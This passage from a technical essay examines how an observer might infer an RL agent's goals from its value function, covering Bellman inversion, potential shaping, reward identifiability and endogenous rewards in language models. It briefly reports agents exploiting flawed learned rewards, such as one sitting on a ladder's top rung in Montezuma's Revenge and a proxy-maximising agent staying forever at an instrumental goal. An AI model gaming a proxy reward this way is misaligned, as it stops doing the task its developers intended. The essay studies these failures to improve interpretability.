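Now suppose that cells 1 and 5 of the original corridor each give a reward of 1 and end the episode, and that a state's value again includes its own reward. The values are then 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Both ends are goals, but V doesn't show which one the agent will choose from cell 3, where both directions are equally good. An observer who picked only one global maximum would miss the other goal.

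Local maxima are also less reliable when the rewards differ, because a reward can produce no local maximum, or one that the agent never approaches. If the reward in cell 1 is 0.5, the values of cells 1 to 5 are 0.5, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They rise steadily, as they did when cell 1 gave no reward, so cell 1 is not a local maximum. If the reward is 0.8, only the value of cell 1 changes, to 0.8, which makes it a local maximum. But an agent in cell 2 still moves away from it, because going left is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and going right is worth 0.729.

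A different kind of tie arises in agents that can pursue many goals. Their value function V(s, g) depends on the current goal g as well as the state. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give an example on a line of whole numbers, where the agent moves one step left or right and receives −1 for every step on which it is not at the goal. The best achievable value depends only on the distance d = |s − g|:

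V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

If the agent is at 0, the value is −1 whether the goal is at 1 or −1, but the agent must go right for one and left for the other. So this value, though exact, doesn't determine which way to go.

An observer who can hold the goal fixed and evaluate another position can recover the goal's direction. With γ = 0.9, the value at position 1 is 0 if the goal is 1 and −1.9 if the goal is −1. This comparison may not be possible inside a trained agent, which often stores its goal in compressed form. An encoding that keeps only the distance |s − g| still gives perfect values but loses the direction, which the signed difference s − g would preserve.

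Hyeon and colleagues call an encoding value-sufficient if it preserves everything needed to calculate the value, and action-sufficient if it preserves everything needed to choose the best action. They measure what an encoding lacks for choosing the action by the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S, Z), where A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the encoding. This is how much the full goal would add to what the state and encoding already reveal about the best action. If the goals at 1 and −1 are equally likely and Z is the distance, the missing information is exactly one bit, which is whether to go left or right. A policy that receives only S and Z cannot recover this information through further training.

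They also tested the distinction on block-moving tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching agents. To rule out bad planning, they gave each policy correct intermediate goals taken from a successful path. Policies succeeded much less often with an encoding learned from values than with one trained together with the policy, even though the learned values rose consistently along successful paths. Rising values are good evidence that an agent is getting closer to some goal, but they may not be enough for an observer to identify that goal.

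### Flat directions

So far, each peak has been a single state. Now suppose an agent's state is a point (x, y) and V(x, y) = −x². The value reaches its maximum of 0 wherever x = 0, so the peak is a whole line. This maximum is degenerate because, at every point on the line, the second derivative is 0 in the y direction, although it is −2 in the x direction.

A zero second derivative suggests that V may be flat but does not prove it. The function −x² − y⁴ also has a zero second derivative in y at the origin, but its maximum there is unique. The observer has to evaluate V some distance away to find out whether it is flat.

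An agent's value function V can be flat in y even when the agent cares a great deal about y. So if V is highest at x = 0 and flat in y, the simplest explanation, that the agent wants x to be 0 and doesn't care about y, may be wrong.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on sunny days and 0 on rainy ones, and each day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, regardless of the weather on other days. If value counts only rewards from the next day onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in both sun and rain, because today's weather doesn't affect future rewards. The agent's preference for sun is therefore hidden. If value also counts today's reward, it is 5.5 in sun and 4.5 in rain. This reveals the preference, but an observer may wrongly conclude that the agent is trying to bring about sunshine, which it cannot do. When an agent cannot change a variable, its value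 function can therefore hide a preference about that variable or make the preference look like a goal the agent is pursuing.

V can also be flat because y is very easy to change. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a lamp on, and it can switch the lamp on within the same step. Its value is 10 whether the lamp is on or off now, because it will collect every future reward either way. The agent will always turn the lamp on, but an observer looking at V would conclude that the lamp doesn't matter to it.

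Finally, y may never have varied during training. If it was always 0, then −x² and −x² − y² are both correct for every state the agent visited, and which one a network learns depends on how it extrapolates. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always next to the end wall in training, so the training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

These agents would behave differently if someone changed y, or gave them a new way to change it. V alone does not distinguish them, so an observer also needs to know what each agent's actions can affect, how the program counts rewards and what varied in training.

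### When the value function is flat everywhere

The slope in the corridor came entirely from discounting. With γ = 1, a reward is worth the same however long it takes to arrive. If the agent always reaches cell 5 in the end, all five cells have a value of 1, so every cell is a global maximum.

Chess is a larger example of this. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses it as a rare case where the reward function is easy to write down: 1 for each winning state, −1 for each losing state and 0 for every other position, ignoring draws. Without discounting, and with perfect play, every position from which a player can force a win has a value of 1 for that player, so a position 30 moves from checkmate has the same value as checkmate itself. V shows who will win, but most of its highest-valued positions are ordinary-looking boards in the middle of a game.

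A penalty for each step restores the slope. In the number-line example from Hyeon and colleagues, V* becomes −d when γ = 1, so it still has a single peak at the goal. Whether the method works can therefore depend on a design choice that has little to do with the agent's goal.

### Goals of maintaining, avoiding or repeating something

An agent's goal may be to stay in certain states rather than just to reach them. Suppose a controller gets a reward of 1 for every step on which a room's temperature is within a certain range, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once the temperature is in range, the controller can keep it there, so every state in the range has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A state d steps outside the range has a value of 10 × 0.9^d. Suppose a second controller gets a single reward of 10 for reaching the range, after which the episode ends. Its value function is identical to the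 first controller's. An observer can infer the right range from V, but not whether the controller aims to stay in it or only to reach it once.

A goal of maintaining something can still affect how V responds to changes. Naderi and colleagues set the Crafter agent's health and water level to low or high, and compared scenes with water in view with the same scenes after replacing the water with grass. In 82.25% of cases, seeing water added value when health and water were both low, and added more than in any of the other combinations they compared. The figure for food was 83.24%. No single state of "having found water" always has the highest value, so a search for peaks in V would miss the agent's need, which appears in how much more value seeing water adds when health and water are low.

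When the goal is to avoid something, the value function may have no informative peak. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor is a pit that gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, no other cell gives any reward, and a step right from cell 5 leaves the agent where it is. An agent that never falls in has values of −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The four safe cells tie for the highest value, so only the minimum is informative. If 10% of steps to the right accidentally take the agent left, the values become −1, −0.098, −0.010, −0.0015 and −0.0007. Cell 5 is now a unique peak, and the agent walks there and stays. But it does so only because cell 5 is far from the pit, and it would head for cell 1 if the pit were at cell 5.

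Sequeira and Gervasio trained an agent with a strong aversion of this kind in Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river to reach a lily pad. The reward for reaching a lily pad was 5,000, and the penalty for dying in the river was 10,000 for this agent and 200 for the others. In 2,000 test games, the agent never died in the river or completed the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves.

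They then showed people short clips of three agents and asked where each one spent its time. For the most capable agent, clips of maxima led to fairly accurate answers, with an error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for clips of minima. For the agent that feared water, the result was reversed, with errors of 0.60 for maxima and 0.03 for minima. This is only indirect evidence about inferring goals, since the questions were about behaviour and ability, and neither kind of clip helped people work out where the fearful agent needed practice. But it does suggest that looking only at high-valued states is a poor way to understand an agent that mostly acts to avoid things.

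Repeated goals produce peaks in the value function that the agent keeps leaving. Sequeira and Gervasio mention Asteroids, where destroying an asteroid may be a local maximum, but more asteroids soon arrive. The same thing happens on a circular track of four cells where the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it crosses the line from cell 4 into cell 1. With γ = 0.9, the values of cells 1 to 4 are about 2.12, 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91, so the value is highest just before the line and lowest just after it. An observer who took cell 4 for a target state would expect the agent to stop there, but its goal is to keep going round.

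### Treating means as ends

A state can have a high value only because it leads to something else. This is harmless if the observer only wants to find the state where V is highest and that state is the goal. It becomes a problem when the observer treats V as a measure of how much the agent wants each state for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how much damage this confusion can do when someone uses the result as a reward function for an AI system. The goals in the paper are a human's, but the mathematics is the same for any agent.

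Their example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1 and the *terminal goal* gives M, a large positive number. There are two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" succeeds with a small probability ε on each attempt. In the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, losing 1 on every step.

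Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy always chooses "move", which earns

r* = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

They define the value of a state as the expected total by which the rewards from that state onwards exceed this average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the average is about 1.12. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The terminal goal correctly has the highest value, but the instrumental goal has almost 90% of that value despite having the lowest reward of the three states.

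Now suppose someone builds a proxy reward function r̂ that mixes the true reward with the value. Up to a change of scale and the addition of a constant, which make no difference to the best policy,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here β is the degree of confusion. At β = 0, the proxy is the true reward, and at β = 1 it is the value function. A policy that maximises the proxy will either keep cycling through the three states or stay at the instrumental goal, depending on which gives the higher average. For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the formulas give:

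| β | Average proxy reward from cycling | Average proxy reward from staying | True average reward of the policy that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The switch happens at β ≈ 0.126. The confusion does no harm below that point, but above it the agent goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which gives the worst possible average reward in this environment. The terminal goal still has by far the largest proxy reward, but visiting it means going back to the common state and waiting 15 steps on average for another chance.

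The main theorem generalises this. For any fixed minimum degree of confusion β, however small, maximising the proxy is guaranteed to give a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient, but these bounds are loose. For β = 0.01, the bound on the terminal reward M is 90,000, yet M = 300 and ε = 1/300 are already enough, because the critical β is roughly ε + 1/M when both terms are small.

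The environment is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the rewarding state often but can stay indefinitely in a state with high value and below-average reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in many complex environments with these features, but they proved it only for the three-state example. They also concede that a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. If the agent could return to the terminal goal immediately, the same confusion might do very little harm.

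Developers can learn a value function by mistake when they mean to learn a reward function. They often infer the reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, assuming that people compare only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If two pieces start in the same state and lead to s₁ and s₁′ after one step, the reward at the start cancels out, and the choice depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). An algorithm built on the developers' assumption will then learn V, plus a constant, in place of the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove this for unlimited data of this kind, provided that the comparisons link all the states. In their example, the learned reward leads to the worst outcome with M as low as 1.08 when ε = 1/15. Longer pieces of behaviour give a mixture of reward and value instead.

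They point to an earlier experiment with Atari games in which something similar seems to have happened. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top because that is good progress. The agent could collect this reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Someone who inferred a player's goal from the high-valued states and trained a new agent to pursue it could get the same result.

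One way to avoid the problem is to compare actions only within the same state. The advantage of an action, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. At the instrumental goal in the example, "move" has an advantage of 0 and "stay" has one of about −2.12, so an agent that used the advantage as its reward would move on. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others showing that this substitution preserves the best policies, although agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The substitution is a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. But the advantage is 0 for the best action in every state, including the terminal goal. An observer can use it to tell what the agent will do, but it no longer contains the reward of M that makes the trip worthwhile.

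## Recovering the reward from the value function

A search for peaks goes wrong because values include later rewards. An observer who knows where the agent goes next can subtract these by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P^π(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here P^π(s′ | s) is the probability that an agent following its policy moves from s to s′. In matrix form, R = (I − γP^π)V, where I is the identity matrix. If γ is below 1, I − γP^π has an inverse, so once the dynamics, policy and discount factor are fixed, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function of the form R(s).

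An observer who has the Q-values can find a reward for each action, including actions the agent never takes:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

### Inverting the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, nothing follows cell 5, so its reward equals its value, 1. Cell 4 leads to cell 5, so its reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Cell 3's reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for cells 2 and 1, so the recovered rewards match the true reward function.

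The same subtraction works in several cases where the highest values were misleading:

| Case | Values | Recovered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 and 5 both give 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Cell 1 gives 0.5, cell 5 gives 1 | 0.5, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Reward for entering cell 5 | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0 | 1 for the step from cell 4, 0 for the others |
| Two coins, in order of visit | 1.81, 0.9, 1, 0 | 1, 0 and 1 for the three steps |
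| No discounting | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The formula recovers the reward of 0.5 in the second row even though cell 1 is not a local maximum, and it recovers the goal in the last row even though V is flat.

V depends only on the actions the agent takes, so the rewards for other actions can't be recovered from it. Suppose every step to the left has a reward of −0.1. The agent never steps left, so this penalty doesn't change V. But it lowers the Q-value of a step left from cell 4 from 0.729 to 0.629, and the formula for r(s, a) then gives 0.629 − 0.9 × 0.81 = −0.1.

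### What the observer must already know

The subtraction only works if the observer knows which state comes next. An observer who thinks that cell 4 leads to cell 5 calculates a reward of 0 for cell 4, while one who thinks that the agent stays in cell 4 calculates 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second answer is also consistent with cell 4's value, since an agent that collects 0.09 on every step forever has a value of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

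A wrong discount factor also distorts the result. With γ taken as 0.95, cell 4's reward comes out as 0.9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.05, and the rewards of cells 3, 2 and 1 as about −0.045, −0.041 and −0.036. The observer would conclude that the agent wants to reach cell 5 but dislikes every cell before it. In this corridor, the error in the reward of each cell before the goal is the true discount factor minus the assumed one, multiplied by the value of the next cell. Assuming too low a discount factor therefore produces small positive rewards in these cells.

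The two temperature controllers with identical values show how much the recovered reward can depend on the dynamics. Every state within the range had a value of 10. If the controller goes on running there, the formula gives a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 per step, so its goal is to stay in the range. If the episode ends there, the formula gives a single reward of 10 for reaching the range. The observer can tell these goals apart only by knowing whether the episode ends.

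The formula also needs the dynamics on which the agent's values are based, which we can loosely call its beliefs, even where those beliefs are false. Suppose someone builds a wall between cells 4 and 5 after training, and the critic still gives cell 4 a value of 0.9. An observer who uses the new dynamics, in which a step right from cell 4 goes nowhere, calculates a reward of 0.09 and wrongly concludes that the agent likes cell 4. An observer who uses the old dynamics calculates the correct reward.

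The value function alone can't determine both the agent's beliefs and its goal. Whatever dynamics the observer assumes, the formula returns a reward function that fits the values perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the dynamics were right. There are also more unknowns than values. The corridor's value function supplies five numbers, but the rewards are five unknowns and the probabilities of moving between the five cells add another 20.

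*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as a triangle connecting an agent's policy, its goal and its world model, which predicts the effects of actions. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and a world model. The paper's theorem derives the world model from the policy and the goals.

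### Potential shaping

Even an observer with the right dynamics and discount factor may recover a reward that looks nothing like the agent's goal, because developers often add extra rewards to speed up training. For example, an agent rewarded only at the exit of a large maze may wander for a long time before finding it by chance, so a developer might also reward the agent for getting closer to the exit.

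Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that doesn't change the best policy. The developer chooses any function Φ(s), called a potential, and changes the reward for each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential must be 0 once the episode is over. To find the effect on the values, add up the discounted extra rewards along a path that starts in s₀:

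[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a term in an adjacent bracket, so the new values are V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and, similarly, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. But the developer can choose any Φ, so the values can take any shape. The table shows how three potentials change the values in the corridor, where the agent walks to cell 5 every time.

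| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V without shaping | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| V′ if Φ = V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V′ if Φ is −2 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere | 0.656 | 2.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| V′ if Φ is −0.1 for each step from cell 5 | 1.056 | 1.029 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |

If Φ = V, the agent no longer gets a reward for reaching cell 5, and it gets a negative reward for turning back. For example, a step left from cell 4 gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

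If Φ is −2 in cell 2, the agent gets a reward of 2 for leaving cell 2 and a penalty of 1.8 for entering it. The value function now peaks in cell 2, but the agent gains nothing by returning there. An agent in cell 3 that steps into cell 2 and out again gets −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0. Without the penalty, it could go back and forth between the two cells forever. Starting in cell 2, that would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5, and the agent would never go to cell 5. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential.

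The last potential in the table is the most realistic. It rewards progress towards the exit, and Ng and colleagues show how to construct potentials from distances and subgoals. Yet this potential puts the peak in cell 1, furthest from the goal.

Shaping makes a critic harder to interpret in practice, because a critic trained on a shaped reward learns V − Φ. A helpful potential Φ is usually a good guess at V, and the better the guess, the flatter the critic's values. Any remaining peaks may show only where the developer's guess was wrong. An observer who knows Φ can add it back to recover V, so it is worth finding out whether the developers used shaping before examining the critic's values.

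At best, inverting the Bellman equation recovers R′, the reward the agent trained on, which still includes the shaping. The result can be worse if the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state. With the potential of −2 in cell 2, the formula for R(s) then gives −1.8 in cell 1, 2 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 5. An agent with those rewards would go back and forth between cells 2 and 3, which this agent doesn't do. The observer could at least tell from this mismatch that the assumption is wrong.

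A potential can enter an agent's values through initialisation as well as shaping. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared an agent that learns from shaped rewards with one that learns from the original rewards but whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s). The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, but their Q-values differ by Φ(s) in every state at every stage. An agent's initialisation can therefore matter as much to an observer as what it trained on, at least until learning has removed the effect of the starting values.

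*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes can also preserve it, and an observer who knows only how the agent behaves there can't rule them out.

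### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function an observer cannot detect from each kind of data. They assume the observer has unlimited data and knows the dynamics, so the ambiguity they describe remains even under the best conditions. They also let the reward depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

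| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average; any change to impossible steps |
| A noisy policy that favours better actions, with a known noise level | The same changes, and potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves exactly those actions optimal |

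The changes in the first row are easy to overlook. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 4 takes the agent to cell 5 with probability 0.9 and back to cell 3 with probability 0.1. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 5 expects a reward of 0.9 from this step. An agent that instead gets 9 only for slipping back to cell 3 also expects 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The two agents are rewarded for opposite outcomes, but if their other rewards are the same, their Q-values are identical.

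If someone then fixes the floor, the step right is worth 1 to one agent and 0 to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the states and actions with new transition probabilities, some reward function produces them and still fits the old Q-values exactly. Without further assumptions, even a perfect Q-function therefore doesn't determine what the agent would find rewarding where the dynamics have changed.

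This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If it depends only on the current state and action, the Q-function fixes it uniquely. If it depends only on the current state, the value function of a known policy is enough, which is why inverting the corridor gave a single answer. (Whether an observer is entitled to such a restriction is a question about structural assumptions.)

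The second row concerns policies that sometimes choose worse actions. In a Boltzmann-rational policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where A* is the advantage and a higher β means less noise. With β = 10, such an agent in the corridor steps right about 85% of the time from cell 4 but only 66% of the time from cell 1, because a wrong step loses 0.171 in value in cell 4 and 0.066 in cell 1. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much a wrong step loses in each state, which an observer couldn't learn from perfect behaviour. The observer needs to know β, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. The observer still can't detect potential shaping, because it doesn't affect advantages.

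Skalse and colleagues get the same result for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for the randomness of their choices. (These agents turn up again below, in the work on language models.)

The ambiguity is greatest when the observer knows only which actions are optimal. They can then choose any function Ψ(s) as the agent's value function and find rewards to match. The rewards must make each optimal action worth exactly Ψ(s), counting later rewards, and every other action worth less, by any amount. Any five values for the corridor's cells, even ones that fall steadily towards cell 5, are therefore compatible with an agent that always walks right. The ambiguity grows if the observer sees only one optimal action and can't be sure that the others are worse. A reward of 0 everywhere then also fits, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell pointed out this degenerate solution in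 2000.

An observer who has the Q-function should infer the reward from it rather than from the policy, because the policy contains less information about the reward. Any reward function that fits the Q-values is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Ambiguity about the reward matters only when the observer wants to predict what the agent would do in an environment with different dynamics.

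### Recovering the dynamics when the rewards are known

If someone already knows the rewards, they can solve for the agent's beliefs about the dynamics instead. Letcher and colleagues do this with a method called P-learning, which starts with a guess at the dynamics and adjusts it to better fit the agent's Q-values, policy and known rewards. Q-learning does the reverse, adjusting the values to fit the world.

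In a deterministic environment, this amounts to matching numbers. Suppose the agent gets its reward on entering cell 5. An action that leads to a state s′ must have a Q-value of

M(s′) = r(s′) + γV(s′)

For cells 1 to 5, M is 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A step right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9, and only cell 4 has that M, so the step must lead there. Cells equally far from the goal would have the same M, but adding a small random amount to each state's reward almost always breaks such ties. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every possible reward function.

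When actions have random outcomes, the observer has to find a probability for every possible next state. Each goal gives only one equation for a given state and action, so the theorem for the general case requires at least as many goals as there are states. With fewer goals, several sets of dynamics can fit the Q-values equally well, and P-learning's answer depends partly on its initial guess. With four or more states, there are environments whose dynamics cannot be identified from a single reward function, even with the Q-values for every policy and discount factor. For continuous deterministic environments, one of the theorems requires a set of goals that covers the whole state space.

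In experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. In FourRooms, a gridworld of four connected rooms, the dynamics could be recovered almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, and its state includes the angle and speed of each. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. The learned Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, and these did almost as well as the best possible policies on three goals that were not part of the original training. One of these goals was to reach a particular speed at each joint, although the original training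 had rewarded only positions.

They also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each. The better the agents of a given size did at their training goals, the smaller the error in their recovered dynamics, with a rank correlation of −0.98. However, this result comes from one simple environment, and network size could be driving both performance and error.

These results are encouraging for goal inference because they show that an observer can solve the Bellman equation backwards for a real neural network, even when its values are rough. They also suggest that beliefs may be easier to infer than goals. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one agent trained to reach positions and another to reach speeds. The dynamics recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so the agents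 had made similar mistakes about how the car moves.

But P-learning takes the reward function for every goal as given, and someone trying to infer a goal doesn't know the reward function. In the corridor, an observer who wrongly assumes that cell 4 gives a reward of 0.09 will conclude that the agent believes it stays in cell 4, and the two errors will be perfectly consistent with each other. The theorems for random environments also need many reward functions, while most agents that someone might want to investigate have only one.

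This problem may be avoidable if the agent can pursue several goals and the observer knows some of them. The observer could use the known goals to recover the agent's beliefs, then use those beliefs to invert the values for the unknown goal. This requires the agent's Q-values for the unknown goal and assumes that the agent relies on the same beliefs for all its goals. The MountainCar result makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't establish it. P-learning doesn't cover agents without Q-values or agents that see only part of the state, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it in very large finite environments.

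If an agent follows instructions, an observer might be able to find its beliefs without using its values. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate a transition probability by offering the agent a choice between two tasks. In one, a given action must have a certain outcome at most k times in n attempts, and in the other, more than k times. A competent agent picks the task that is more likely to succeed, so the observer can estimate the probability from the k at which its choice changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of the world. In both papers, the observer knows the agent's goals because the observer chose them.

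### Reading a reward out of a language model

One of these difficulties does not arise with language models. When a model writes a token, the next state is the text so far plus that token, so the observer knows the dynamics exactly. This makes it tempting to look for a reward function inside the model.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains one. Their argument starts from the model's logits, the scores f(s, a) that it gives to each possible next token a after the text s. It turns these scores into probabilities as follows:

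π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(f(s, b)/α)

An agent that maximises reward plus α times the randomness of its choices uses the same formula, with its Q-values in place of the logits. Li and colleagues show that training a model to predict text also solves a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, in which the writers of the text are experts who maximise an unknown reward in this way. They therefore treat the logits as Q-values and invert the corresponding Bellman equation, without discounting:

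r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(f(s, b)/α)

They call the result the endogenous reward. Substituting the formula for the probabilities gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This is potential shaping again, with −V as the potential. Apart from the shaping, the recovered reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so for a given prompt the recovered reward is higher for answers the model was already more likely to write. For example, if the model would write one answer with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.005, and α = 1, the reward of the first is higher by log 4 ≈ 1.39.

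The rewards of individual tokens mean even less. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in a text leaves every probability unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine that number. But the number changes V at that point, and therefore the rewards of the tokens just before and after it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that the true reward is impossible to approximate even with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

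They prove the weaker claim that if the model's probabilities are close to the expert's, the recovered reward ranks pairs of responses much as the true reward would. Their bound on the difference between the two sets of preferences grows with the length of the response. Since the difference can be at most 1, the bound for a response of 1,000 tokens with α = 1 is informative only if the model's largest error in any token's log-probability is below 0.002, which seems hard to achieve.

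The endogenous reward does have practical uses. On the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench, it picked the better of two responses 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no extra training. On the hardest comparisons it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. When Li and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model further, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

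None of this shows that the recovered reward is the model's goal. The theory is about the goals of the people who wrote the training text, and it treats them as one expert with one reward function. The reward also changes with the prompt. The model picked the preferred response in 76.89% of academic comparisons when instructed to judge as an academic, and in 30.41% of the same comparisons when instructed to judge for entertainment.

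A more basic objection is that the algebra of the inversion works for any logits, including those of a network with random weights. The formula produces a reward function for which that network's random output is optimal. If every possible network passes a test for having a goal, passing it is no evidence of one. The same problem arose for the observer in the corridor, who could fit a reward to any dynamics.

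Later papers vary in how cautiously they treat this idea. *LC-ERD* (2026), on improving language models' reasoning, presents its own proof that logits are Q-values and uses the same formula to recover a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the result and its assumptions, including that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, which is hard to believe of text collected from the internet. Xu and colleagues, who found the value neurons described earlier, use the same equations to explain why a model might contain such neurons, but they offer the argument as motivation and state that it is not a rigorous proof.

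### Interpreting a recovered reward

Suppose an observer solves all of these problems and recovers a reward function that matches the agent's rewards in every state they can check. In the corridor, they could read the goal off the list of five numbers. For an agent that plays a game from images, the result would be another neural network, which maps an image to a number. The observer would still have to work out which features of the image determine that number.

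In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, an early attempt to do this, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed that a good match can be misleading. They trained networks directly on the true rewards, which is much easier than inferring rewards from values. In one gridworld, the goal block was in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent got a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise.

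The trained network matched these rewards closely. But when the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected its output, the image from before the agent's move had little effect, even though that image is needed to tell where the block had been. They suspected that the output depended only on whether a goal block was visible after the move, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with made-up images that would never occur in the game. The network gave a reward of about 1 when the block was removed, about 0 when there was a block in each corner and the agent covered one of them, and a large negative reward when there were many blocks.

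So the network rewarded the absence of visible goal blocks. In the original game, this is the same as rewarding the agent for reaching the goal. If the game also contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this network's rewards would seek out that object and earn no true reward.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mainly on the score display. A change in the displayed score always meant that the player had just earned a reward, so the network didn't need any other information about the game. When the researchers removed the display, the network's output became much noisier. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

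However, a strange reward function doesn't necessarily lead to strange behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put goal blocks in both corners throughout the game, the gridworld network's rewards were badly wrong, but a policy trained on them earned almost exactly as much true reward as one trained on the correct rewards. Their techniques could show when the network's output would change, but not whether the change would affect what an agent does. Potential shaping is one reason that a change in rewards may not affect behaviour.

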